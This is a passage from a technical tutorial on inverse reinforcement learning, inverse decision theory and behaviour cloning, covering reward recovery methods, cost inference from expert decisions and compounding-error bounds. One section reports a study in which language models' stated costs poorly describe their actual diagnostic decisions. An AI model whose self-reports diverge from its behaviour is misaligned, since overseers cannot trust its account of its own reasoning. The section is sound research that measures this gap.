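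When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the plain classifier beat SCIRL and another IRL method as the data grew. The IRL methods compared better when only a few pairs carried a reward, and did best when the reward depended only on the state. Piot and colleagues suggest, without proof, that dense rewards make the immediate choice matter more than its consequences, so a classifier that ignores the future loses little. With state-only rewards, they suggest, one wrong action can lead to a long stretch of bad states. As in the highway test, the IRL methods used the exact dynamics to plan with their rewards.

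### Replacing the model with regression

SCIRL needs feature expectations before it can train the classifier. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, put the classifier first. Any classifier that scores actions will do. Its highest score marks the expert's action, as the highest value of an optimal Q-function would, so the method treats the score q as one and solves the Bellman equation for the reward:

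r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)

Each recorded transition from s to s′ gives one noisy sample of the right-hand side, q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′). Regressing these samples on states and actions averages over the possible next states, so the learner needs no model of the dynamics. The paper proves that the expert is near-optimal for the resulting reward. It also reports good results on a highway simulator and on mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley. However, learning from expert transitions alone again required heuristics.

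A classifier's scores may contain little beyond the labels. If the two-room classifier gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the other, the formula returns 0.1 for every correct action and −0.9 for every wrong one. The expert is optimal for this reward, but the reward only measures agreement with the expert. Constraining the scores during training is one way to get more from them. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) adds a penalty on the reward that the scores imply, which brings the dynamics into the classifier without solving the task. IQ-Learn's penalty has a similar purpose.

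### The logarithm of the policy is a reward

For a soft-optimal expert, the classifier's probabilities directly give a valid reward. At temperature 1, this reward is r(s, a) = log π(a | s), the no-foresight reward under which every soft value is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds its method, GenPQR, on this observation.

The reward log π is good enough for comparing policies in the same environment, because every other reward that fits differs from it only by shaping, which shifts the value of a state by the same amount for all policies. For example, the two-room expert at temperature 1 heads for B or stays there with probability 0.711, so log π is −0.34 for the better action in each room and −1.24 for the worse one. Under this reward, going from A to B and staying there is worth −3.4, while staying in A forever is worth −12.4.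 The difference is 9, exactly as under the true reward.

The choice among these rewards starts to matter when somebody wants to interpret the numbers, or to change the dynamics or the discount factor. Economists traditionally settle it by normalisation, for instance by assuming that doing nothing is worth zero. GenPQR allows any normalisation of the form

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state

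Here μ is a policy (not the feature expectations above), a set of weights over actions that the user chooses along with g. Putting all the weight on one action fixes that action's reward, while equal weights fix the average reward across actions. The weights may differ from state to state.

### One classifier and one linear equation

GenPQR has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier to the expert's actions and take the logarithm of its probabilities, û(s, a) = log π̂(a | s).
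2. Solve Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′).
3. Output r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The equation in the second step is linear because it contains no maximum or log-sum-exp. Solving it evaluates the fixed policy μ under the reward û − g, and fitted Q-evaluation, a standard technique, does this from recorded transitions. Starting with Q = 0, the learner computes the right-hand side for each transition using the recorded next state, fits a regression to the results, and repeats with the new Q.

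Every candidate reward has the form log π(a | s) + c(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) c(s′). Substituting this into the normalisation gives a linear equation for c, whose only bounded solution is minus the value of μ under the reward log π − g. The third step shapes log π with this c, so it recovers the one reward that satisfies the normalisation.

Suppose an analyst gives "stay" a reward of 0 in both rooms. Staying in A repeats −1.24 forever, so its Q is −1.24/0.1 = −12.41. The Q for staying in B is −0.34/0.1 = −3.41. Going from A to B has a Q of −0.34 + 0.9 × (−3.41) = −3.41, so its reward is −3.41 + 12.41 = 9. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the reward for "stay" fixed at 0 in A and 1 in B.

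| Room and action | log π | Q, "stay" worth 0 | Reward | Q, "stay" worth 0 in A and 1 in B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.24 | −12.41 | 0 | −12.41 | 0 |
| A, go | −0.34 | −3.41 | 9 | −12.41 | 0 |
| B, stay | −0.34 | −3.41 | 0 | −13.41 | 1 |
| B, go | −1.24 | −12.41 | −9 | −13.41 | 1 |

The first normalisation returns +9 for entering B and −9 for leaving it, while the second returns the true reward. Both explain the expert's choices perfectly, so the analyst cannot determine which assumption was right from any amount of behavioural data. In the rewired building, a planner using the first reward would stay in A.

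Outside data can sometimes supply the normalisation. For example, we might have a separate record of the average outcome in each state under the expert's policy, but not of the actions taken. If we set μ = π and let g equal those averages, the normalisation holds by construction. In the two rooms the averages are 0 and 1, so we again recover the true reward.

### How much data GenPQR needs

The *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* paper bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward over the states and actions in the expert's data. Up to constants and logarithms, with n recorded transitions and enough rounds of regression,

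error ≲ √(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) × [ ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p·n)) ]

The term ε_F is the error that remains because the regression class cannot represent every right-hand side in the second step, and more data will not reduce it. d_F and d_U measure the complexity of the regression and classifier classes. The smallest probability of any action, p, appears because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. C₁ is the largest ratio μ(a | s)/π(a | s), and C₂ is C₁ multiplied by further ratios that compare the states in the data with those μ would visit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors accumulate over future steps.

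With "stay" as the reference action, C₁ is 1/0.289, or about 3.5, for the expert at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 the expert stays in A about once in 8,100 choices, so C₁ is about 8,100 and the bound is practically useless. Choosing the expert's usual action in each room as the reference lowers C₁ to nearly 1, but p remains tiny. The theory does not cover a fully deterministic expert, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. The user must also know the temperature.

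GenPQR generalises DeepPQR, which Geng, Nassif and colleagues published in 2020. Both methods start with an estimated policy, but DeepPQR requires a single reference action, the anchor, whose reward is known in every state. It learns the anchor's Q-function only from transitions in which the expert took that action, and then needs another regression to get the reward. GenPQR's regressions can use every transition. DeepPQR's bound applies to a specific neural network and requires the policy estimate to be accurate everywhere, whereas GenPQR's covers more kinds of model and requires accuracy only on average.

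The experiments used DeepPQR's simulated environment, with five-dimensional states, five actions and an anchor action with zero reward. Both methods received the same policy estimate from AIRL, and the table gives the mean squared error of the estimated reward over 100 repetitions.

| Demonstrations | Anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Rare | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | Rare | 1.48 | 0.76 |
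| 2,500 | Common | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when anchor data are scarce. With 2,500 demonstrations, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In a test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 outcome records cut GenPQR's error from 0.44 to 0.21.

GenPQR's error also depends on the methods used to estimate the policy and fit the regressions. With 1,000 demonstrations and a neural network for the regressions, its error was 0.37 when the policy came from plain behaviour cloning and 0.63 when it came from AIRL. With boosted decision trees instead of the network, the error was 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79. Using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40. The simulated expert was soft-optimal at a known temperature and the anchor's reward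 was zero, so these tests measure estimation error when the model of the expert and the normalisation are both correct.

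## Inferring an expert's costs from classification decisions

Sometimes the expert's task is classification. For example, a radiologist looks at a breast scan and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests, without knowing whether she has cancer. Recalling a healthy patient is a false alarm, and sending home one with cancer is a miss. Inverse decision theory (IDT) uses such decisions to infer how the expert weighs the two kinds of mistake.

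Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, applied the idea to medicine, where losses are hard to specify because they involve both patients' health and money. They worked out which losses would make the standard care for precancerous cervical lesions optimal, and found evidence in favour of that care. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, gave the first statistical analysis of how many decisions such an inference needs.

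IDT infers the loss function from an expert's decisions, whereas ordinary supervised learning uses a given loss function, often one that counts all mistakes equally, to find a good decision rule. Unlike sequential IRL, IDT involves no planning, because recalling one patient has no effect on who comes next. The difficulty is that the radiologist has only a probability to act on, while the expert in the two-room example always knows which room it is in.

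### From a threshold to a cost ratio

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition, given everything the expert has seen. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against the correct decision for the same patient. Recalling the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and sending her home has an expected cost of pC_FN. Recall is therefore better when

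pC_FN > (1 − p)C_FP, or equivalently p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training a classifier to estimate probabilities and then using known costs to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. IDT does the reverse, inferring the ratio of the costs from the expert's decisions. If the expert's threshold is t, then C_FN/C_FP = (1 − t)/t.

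Suppose a radiologist recalls everyone whose risk of cancer is above 2 per cent. A miss then weighs 0.98/0.02 = 49 times as much as a false alarm. An observer who sees only individual decisions can only estimate a range for the threshold. If the radiologist recalls a patient at 3 per cent but not one at 1 per cent, the ratio lies between about 32 and 99. Recalling another patient at 40 per cent would not narrow this range.

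A full cost table has four entries, since correct decisions can be costly too. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number affects the choice, provided that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one. Adding the same amount to both costs for sick patients raises the average cost equally under every decision rule, so it changes no decision, much as potential shaping shifts all returns from a state equally. The same holds for healthy patients, and rescaling all the costs also leaves decisions unchanged. Laidlaw and Russell therefore set the cost of a false alarm to c and the cost of a miss to 1 − c, which makes c the threshold.

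This leaves the absolute size of the costs unknown. If the expert can gather more evidence at a cost before deciding, that cost can serve as a unit for measuring the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses a decision-maker who incurs a fixed cost for each observation and stops when another one is no longer worth it. An observer who sees this behaviour in several environments can try to infer the costs of mistakes as multiples of the cost of one observation.

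### Why borderline cases reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell's main theorem assumes that the observer knows the probability p for every case and that the expert always applies the threshold c. The observer picks any estimate ĉ that agrees with all the decisions. Suppose that at least a fraction p_c·ε of cases have probabilities within ε above c, and at least the same fraction within ε below it. The estimate is then within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

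m ≥ log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

Here p_c is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. The proof needs only one case from each side, because the estimate must lie between a recalled patient just above c and a dismissed one just below it. The probability that m cases all miss the upper interval is at most (1 − p_c·ε)ᵐ, which is at most δ/2 for this m, and the same bound holds for the lower interval.

In the screening example, suppose one patient in 20 has a risk between 1 and 2 per cent and one in 20 between 2 and 3 per cent, evenly distributed within each range. Then 74 decisions are enough to place the threshold between 1 and 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With the same confidence, 740 decisions place it between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, which puts the cost ratio between about 47 and 52. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the number of decisions needed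 by more than a constant factor. The constant is not small, since their lower bound for the first calculation is only about 6 decisions, compared with 74.

The theorem limits the error in the threshold, but a small error in the threshold can produce a large error in the ratio. At a threshold of 50 per cent, an error of one percentage point changes the ratio by about 4 per cent. At a threshold of 2 per cent, the same error can double it.

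If the right decision is always obvious, p is always 0 or 1, and experts with completely different costs behave identically. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the costs then cannot be inferred from any number of decisions. For example, no official would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement. Their decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result can reveal how they weigh the two. Hiding information from the expert makes the costs identifiable in this setting, although earlier researchers had expected it to make IRL harder.

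The useful cases are those near the expert's decision threshold, which may be far from the most uncertain cases. A patient with a 50 per cent chance of cancer is the most uncertain case possible, but every radiologist with a threshold near 2 per cent will recall her, so the decision doesn't help distinguish between thresholds in that range.

Predicting the expert's decisions in the same clinic is easier than finding the costs, and doesn't require borderline cases. If no patient has a risk between 1 and 3 per cent, any threshold in that range predicts every decision correctly. The choice of threshold matters in another clinic where many patients fall within the range.

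Knowing the costs also helps when the same evidence implies a different risk. Suppose the odds of cancer in a new clinic are three times as high, so that a scan which used to imply a 2 per cent risk now implies 5.8 per cent. A classifier that copied the old decisions would still recall only scans at least as suspicious as that one. A planner using the 49-to-1 cost ratio would also recall some less suspicious scans, because their risk now exceeds 2 per cent. This simple form of transfer works only if the costs are the same in both clinics and the planner knows the new probabilities.

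### Experts who overlook evidence

Real experts don't always use all the evidence. Suppose the radiologist looks only at the scan and ignores the patient's family history.

| Patient | Risk given scan and history | Risk given scan alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 1.5% | Send home |
| Second | 1% | 2.5% | Recall |

The radiologist recalled the patient with the lower full risk, so no threshold on the full risk explains these decisions. They are consistent with a threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent on the scan-only risk, which implies a cost ratio between 39 and 66. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows which evidence the expert uses, the earlier sample bound still holds, with p_c now measuring the density of scan-only risks near the threshold. More generally, their theorem covers experts who choose the best rule from a restricted set, as long as raising c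 never turns a dismissal into a recall.

An observer who does not know what the expert overlooks has to infer that as well. Up to logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of decisions is

m ≈ (α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ))/p_c

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate decision rules are. For an expert who relies on s of n available features, d grows only in proportion to s log n. However, ten times the precision may now take a hundred times as many decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell construct problems in which this is unavoidable.

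The number α limits how much a small change in the expert's costs can affect how well rules based on other evidence imitate the expert. Without such a limit, the costs may be impossible to identify. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, two test results always have the same sign. One expert uses only the first result and considers a miss 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, while another uses only the second and considers a miss two-thirds as bad. Both act exactly when their result is positive, so they always make the same decision despite their opposite priorities.

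Assuming that the expert is close to optimal is not enough to identify the expert's costs precisely. Suppose a radiologist whose true ratio is 49 uses a threshold of 3 per cent instead of 2. Out of 1,000 patients, this sends home 50 who should have been recalled, of whom 1.25 have cancer on average. The extra misses cost as much as 61 false alarms, but the radiologist avoids about 49 false alarms, so the net loss is equivalent to about 12 false alarms. An observer who allows for a loss of this size cannot tell this radiologist from an optimal one whose ratio is 32.

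### Mistaken beliefs that look like costs

Even an expert who uses all the evidence may misjudge the probabilities. Suppose a radiologist always judges the odds of cancer to be twice their true value, and recalls patients whose true risk is above 2 per cent. An observer who assumes the radiologist's beliefs are accurate infers a cost ratio of 49, but the real ratio is 24.5. Observing more decisions would not separate the two explanations, an instance of the general difficulty of telling preferences from errors.

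Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows how beliefs and costs combine in the observed threshold:

t = ω₀C_FP/(ω₀C_FP + ω₁C_FN)

Here ω₁ is the expert's probability that the condition is present divided by the true probability, and ω₀ is the same ratio for its absence. Only the products of beliefs and costs appear, so separating them requires a further assumption. If a radiologist recalls smokers once their true risk reaches 1 per cent and non-smokers once it reaches 3 per cent, the apparent cost ratios are 99 and 32. An observer who assumes that a miss is equally bad in both groups can conclude that the radiologist exaggerates the odds for smokers, relative to non-smokers, about threefold. Without that assumption, the radiologist may instead care more about missing cancer in smokers.

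Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating costs separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and treating a difference as a sign of discrimination. A difference could also come from the expert's mistaken beliefs about one of the groups.

Differences in skill can look like differences in costs too. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimate that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly compensate by diagnosing more readily. Skill explains 39 per cent of the variation in their decisions. Suppose 3 per cent of patients have a disease and two doctors both use the 49-to-1 ratio. A doctor who diagnoses the disease perfectly recalls 3 per cent of patients, while one who learns nothing from the scans recalls everyone.

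Some methods leave beliefs and costs combined. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) scores each case by how far annotators agree, using log[(yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)]. A vote of nine yes to one no scores 1.61 and a tie scores 0, so misclassifying a clear case counts for more. If the annotators are Boltzmann experts with the same beliefs and costs, this score estimates pC_FN − (1 − p)C_FP, divided by their temperature. It is high both for a trivial condition that is almost certainly present and for a grave one that is merely possible. The score may be acceptable for grading classifiers, but it does not reveal how the annotators weigh false negatives against false positives.

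### Judges and missing outcomes

The observer may not know the true probabilities either. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial must predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, and nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done. Detaining someone who would have appeared is a false alarm. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the threshold must be at least as high as the failure rate among released defendants in every group, and no higher than the failure rate among detained defendants in every group. Rambachan replaces the unknown rates for detained defendants with upper limits.

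Random assignment of cases to judges can supply these limits. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants and 9 fail to appear. Even if the 10 detained would all have failed to appear, the total would be only 19. A stricter judge with a comparable 100 releases 50, of whom 5 fail to appear, so at most 14 of the 50 detained, or 28 per cent, would have failed to appear. If the stricter judge also releases defendants from another group who fail to appear 35 per cent of the time, no single cost ratio explains both decisions.

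However, the judge's costs might differ between the two groups. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic may affect the costs, every pattern of decisions is consistent with some set of costs, as long as the limits allow the judge to have useful private information. The same is true if the missing outcomes could take any value. An observer therefore has to say in advance which characteristics may affect the costs, for example race but not previous failures to appear.

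Under a range of such assumptions, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic prediction mistakes. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low- and high-risk defendants. No costs that satisfy the assumptions would make these judges' decisions optimal under accurate beliefs. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a judge with mistaken beliefs can make the same decisions as one with accurate beliefs and different costs.

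### Asking for the probabilities

Another approach is to ask the decision-maker for its probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with language models from 2025 on four simplified diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability of a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted costs by maximum likelihood, assuming Boltzmann choices.

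Adding a deferral option creates two thresholds. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 4 and a deferral 0.2, the best decision is to rule the disease out when its probability is below 5 per cent, diagnose it above 80 per cent and defer in between. Some of the models deferred almost every time under the basic prompt, which implies that deferral has a low cost but leaves few other decisions from which to infer the relative costs of misses and false alarms.

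Yamin and colleagues also asked the models which costs they would use. The table shows how often a model's decision matched the best decision given its stated probability and each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

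Yamin and colleagues fitted the inferred costs to the same decisions they then used them to predict, which gave the inferred costs an advantage over the reported costs. Still, the reported costs were a poor description of what the models did.

These estimates assume that the models act on the probabilities they state. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. A consistent bias can cause larger errors, since a model that always reported half the odds it acted on would appear to have twice its real cost ratio. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether stated probabilities fit an agent's decisions, without requiring the agent to maximise expected utility exactly. Yamin and colleagues use one such test, which checks whether the decision contains information about the outcome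 that the stated probability lacks.

Yamin and colleagues also examined whether the inferred costs still applied after a change in beliefs. If a model's costs stay fixed, an observer can predict how much its losses will fall when it receives the correct probability. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of −0.26. When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, but that calculation uses the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Seeing an explicit probability had made the models defer less readily, so the costs inferred from their original decisions no longer described them.

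## How small errors grow over long tasks

A mistake in a sequential task changes the next state, and the demonstrations may contain nothing like that state. A good driver's demonstrations, for instance, include few examples of steering back from the kerb, so a policy trained to copy them is likely to make another mistake once it has drifted towards the kerb.

How much this matters depends on what the clone does after its first mistake. Suppose two clones in the two-room example learn from an expert who always starts in B and stays there. In B, each clone wrongly leaves one time in 100. Neither has any data on A. One happens to stay in A forever, while the other heads back to B 99 times out of 100. The table gives the expected number of steps each spends in A, which is its loss when rewards are not discounted.

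| Steps in the task, T | Clone that never returns | Clone that returns | T²ε, with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9.99 | 10,000 |

In the expert's states the two clones are equally accurate, so no test on held-out demonstrations could tell them apart.

### The quadratic bound

The last column is a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

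J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ T²ε

where the return J is minus the total cost. Apart from the notation, this is the bound that improved on Syed and Schapire's √ε result. A run contains a disagreement with probability at most Tε, and can then cost up to T more than the expert's.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the largest possible total cost, so it gives no guarantee for a clone that is right 99 per cent of the time. Keeping the bound below a tenth of the maximum cost requires an error rate below 0.1 per cent over 100 steps and below 0.01 per cent over 1,000.

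Quadratic growth can occur, at least while ε is small. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor uses its own previous output as input. If its error rate is ε when the previous output is correct, it can make T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes on average. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the errors were independent.

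### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner gets itself into:

1. Record some runs by the expert and train a policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything and return to step 2.
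5. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. In the two-room example, the first policy eventually enters A, the expert gives "go" as the correct action there, and the next policy can get back.

The guarantee depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the learner itself visits, its extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. The proof uses hybrid policies that follow the learner for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Moving from one hybrid to the next changes one action, which adds at most u when the learner and expert disagree. Adding up the T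 changes gives the bound.

In the two-room example, u is 1 because the expert needs only one step to return. For the clone that returns, the bound over 100 steps is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the actual loss is 0.99. If the door out of B locked behind the agent, u could be as high as 99, and the expert's advice about A would be useless.

DAgger reaches such a policy after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the states visited during training, plus a small remainder. The proof treats training as online learning, in which each round's states may depend on earlier policies. It uses the fact that retraining on all past data does almost as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which requires a strongly convex training loss. The policy class must also contain a policy that fits the expert's answers, since otherwise ε stays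 large no matter how many rounds there are.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A cloned controller kept falling off, and more laps by the human expert did not help because the laps were similar and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's controller no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, leaving no examples of what to do right next to one.

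DAgger is still a standard method in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). Its main drawback is the expert time it requires, and a person may find it hard to say how they would control a car while someone else is driving it badly.

### When cloning does not depend on the horizon

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, n, and reach a much more favourable conclusion. Their learner minimises logarithmic loss, which amounts to maximum likelihood. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the learner's policy class Π, and that a run's total reward lies between 0 and R. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

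J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound. The two rooms have four deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, so the bound is about 41R/n with 95 per cent confidence. About 400 demonstrations keep the loss below a tenth of R, whether each run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon.

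The proof bounds the probability q that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. They earn the same when they never disagree, so the gap is at most Rq. For a deterministic expert, the shift from the expert's states to the learner's does not change q, because both are equally likely to produce any run that contains no disagreement. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit q to a multiple of log(|Π|/δ)/n.

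The older analysis bounded the error per step by log(|Π|/δ)/n and then multiplied by RT. Foster and colleagues note that each part of this argument is tight for some problem. But the first part is tight when mistakes cluster in a few runs, and the second when they are spread thinly over many, so both cannot be tight for the same problem.

The bound can still depend on the horizon T through the size of the policy class. If the learner fits a separate policy for each time step, as Syed and Schapire did, log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and with a reward at every step the bound is again quadratic in T. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that this is unavoidable in the worst case for tabular problems, even when the learner can query the expert. A stochastic expert is also harder to imitate, with the loss shrinking as 1/√n instead of 1/n and scaling with how much the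 expert's random choices affect its return.

DAgger's advantage therefore looks narrower. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two candidate policies in which every learner loses at least a constant times T/n, even if it can query the expert and each mistake adds only 1 to its loss. Querying still helps when each step has its own policy, or when correcting a mistake is easier to learn than avoiding it.

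In their experiments, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. The loss did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated expert.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the class contain the expert. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of steps, the loss can again be as large as RTε. In the racing game, the class probably did not contain the expert, since a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image is unlikely to reproduce a human driver's actions exactly.

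### Continuous actions

With continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, a learner can get close to the expert's action but almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n exact samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its probability of predicting a new value exactly is zero. The disagreement probability q is then 1, so Foster and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee.

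Small inaccuracies can grow exponentially. A simplified version of Simchowitz and colleagues' construction has a single number x as its state, which the expert keeps at zero:

xₜ₊₁ = ±1.05 xₜ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the action, and the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. An expert who knows the sign can cancel any deviation in one step, but the demonstrations never contain a deviation, so the learner cannot infer the sign from them. Near zero, any smooth policy is approximately u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.05 or more. With the wrong sign, an initial error of 0.001 grows to 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

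The full construction uses two systems in which every disturbance dies out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the right expert is in control. This answers the possible objection that the example above is unfair because its system is unstable when left alone. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but the demonstrations require the learner to act in one direction, and any smooth policy that copies them there destabilises one of the two. The learner's class contains the expert in this construction, so having the right class is not enough to prevent the failure.

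| Premise or result | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Deterministic for the fast rate | Smooth and deterministic |
| Actions | The learner can match them exactly | Continuous, so the learner only gets close |
| Learned policy | From a class that contains the expert and does not grow with T | Smooth and memoryless, with any noise independent of the state |
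| Environment | Any, with total reward at most R | Smooth and stable, but unknown to the learner |
| Loss | At most a constant times R/n | In the worst case, at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's states, up to a cap |

The second result is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot showed no such growth despite having continuous actions. But the result covers every algorithm that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including IRL without further access to the environment. If the system itself may be unstable and has enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues prove error growth of 2ᵀ for any learned policy, however complicated.

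In the stable system they constructed, the cloned policy's validation loss fell during training while its error when deployed rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system settles by itself.

Several methods limit this compounding. If the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out, for instance because of added noise, they show how the expert corrects deviations, and the loss of ordinary cloning then grows only linearly in T. Action chunking also helps. The robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations, and in a stable system, errors die out during each chunk. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that merely bases its actions on earlier states reduces compounding by the same amount, which counts against the usual explanation that chunking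 helps by shortening the task to fewer decisions.

A designer can also divide the actions into discrete bins. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), this works if the resulting policy is smooth enough, but some learned divisions have a low error on the expert's data and a much larger one in use. The low-level controller that carries out the robot's actions can also amplify errors. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, bounds the probability of failure by the validation loss multiplied by this amplification, so the controller with the lowest validation loss may not be the safest.

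Robots may still need help learning to recover from errors. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced errors into policies that use chunking and found that states from which the errors clearly shrank were uncommon. The paper recommends explicitly training policies to recover by exposing them to deviations.

### Whether IRL avoids the problem

IRL usually has access to the environment, which changes how errors grow. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods by what they compare. In each case the learner plays a game against an adversary that looks for the largest difference between learner and expert, and ε is the average difference per step that remains after training.

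| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on its own runs and the expert's | The environment | Proportional to εT |
| Long-term values of actions, in the expert's states | Only demonstrations | Proportional to εT² |
| Long-term values of actions, in its own states | The environment and an expert to query | Proportional to εuT |

Most IRL methods and GAIL are in the first row, cloning is in the second and DAgger is in the third. In the third row, u limits the loss from a mistake under every reward the adversary may choose. The ε in the first row works like Chen and colleagues' R-distance, and limits the loss only if the true reward is in the adversary's class.

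The three values of ε measure different things, so the table does not mean that IRL turns a 1 per cent action error into a smaller loss. The clone that never returns from A has an action error of 0.01, but over 100 steps its reward differs from the expert's by 0.366 per step. IRL's training signal includes this larger difference. When a learner tries out its policy, the time it spends in A shows up in training and it continues to learn, whereas cloning measures only the rare mistakes in B.

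Trying out policies can take a huge number of interactions. If each of T steps offers two branches and only one path leads to a reward, a learner may have to search 2ᵀ paths, more than a billion for T = 30. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shortens the search by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations, so it can learn the end of the task first and work backwards. This reduces the number of interactions per round from exponential to polynomial in T, but in the worst case the errors again compound quadratically. The paper's practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these starts with ordinary ones.

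### When the learner cannot copy the expert

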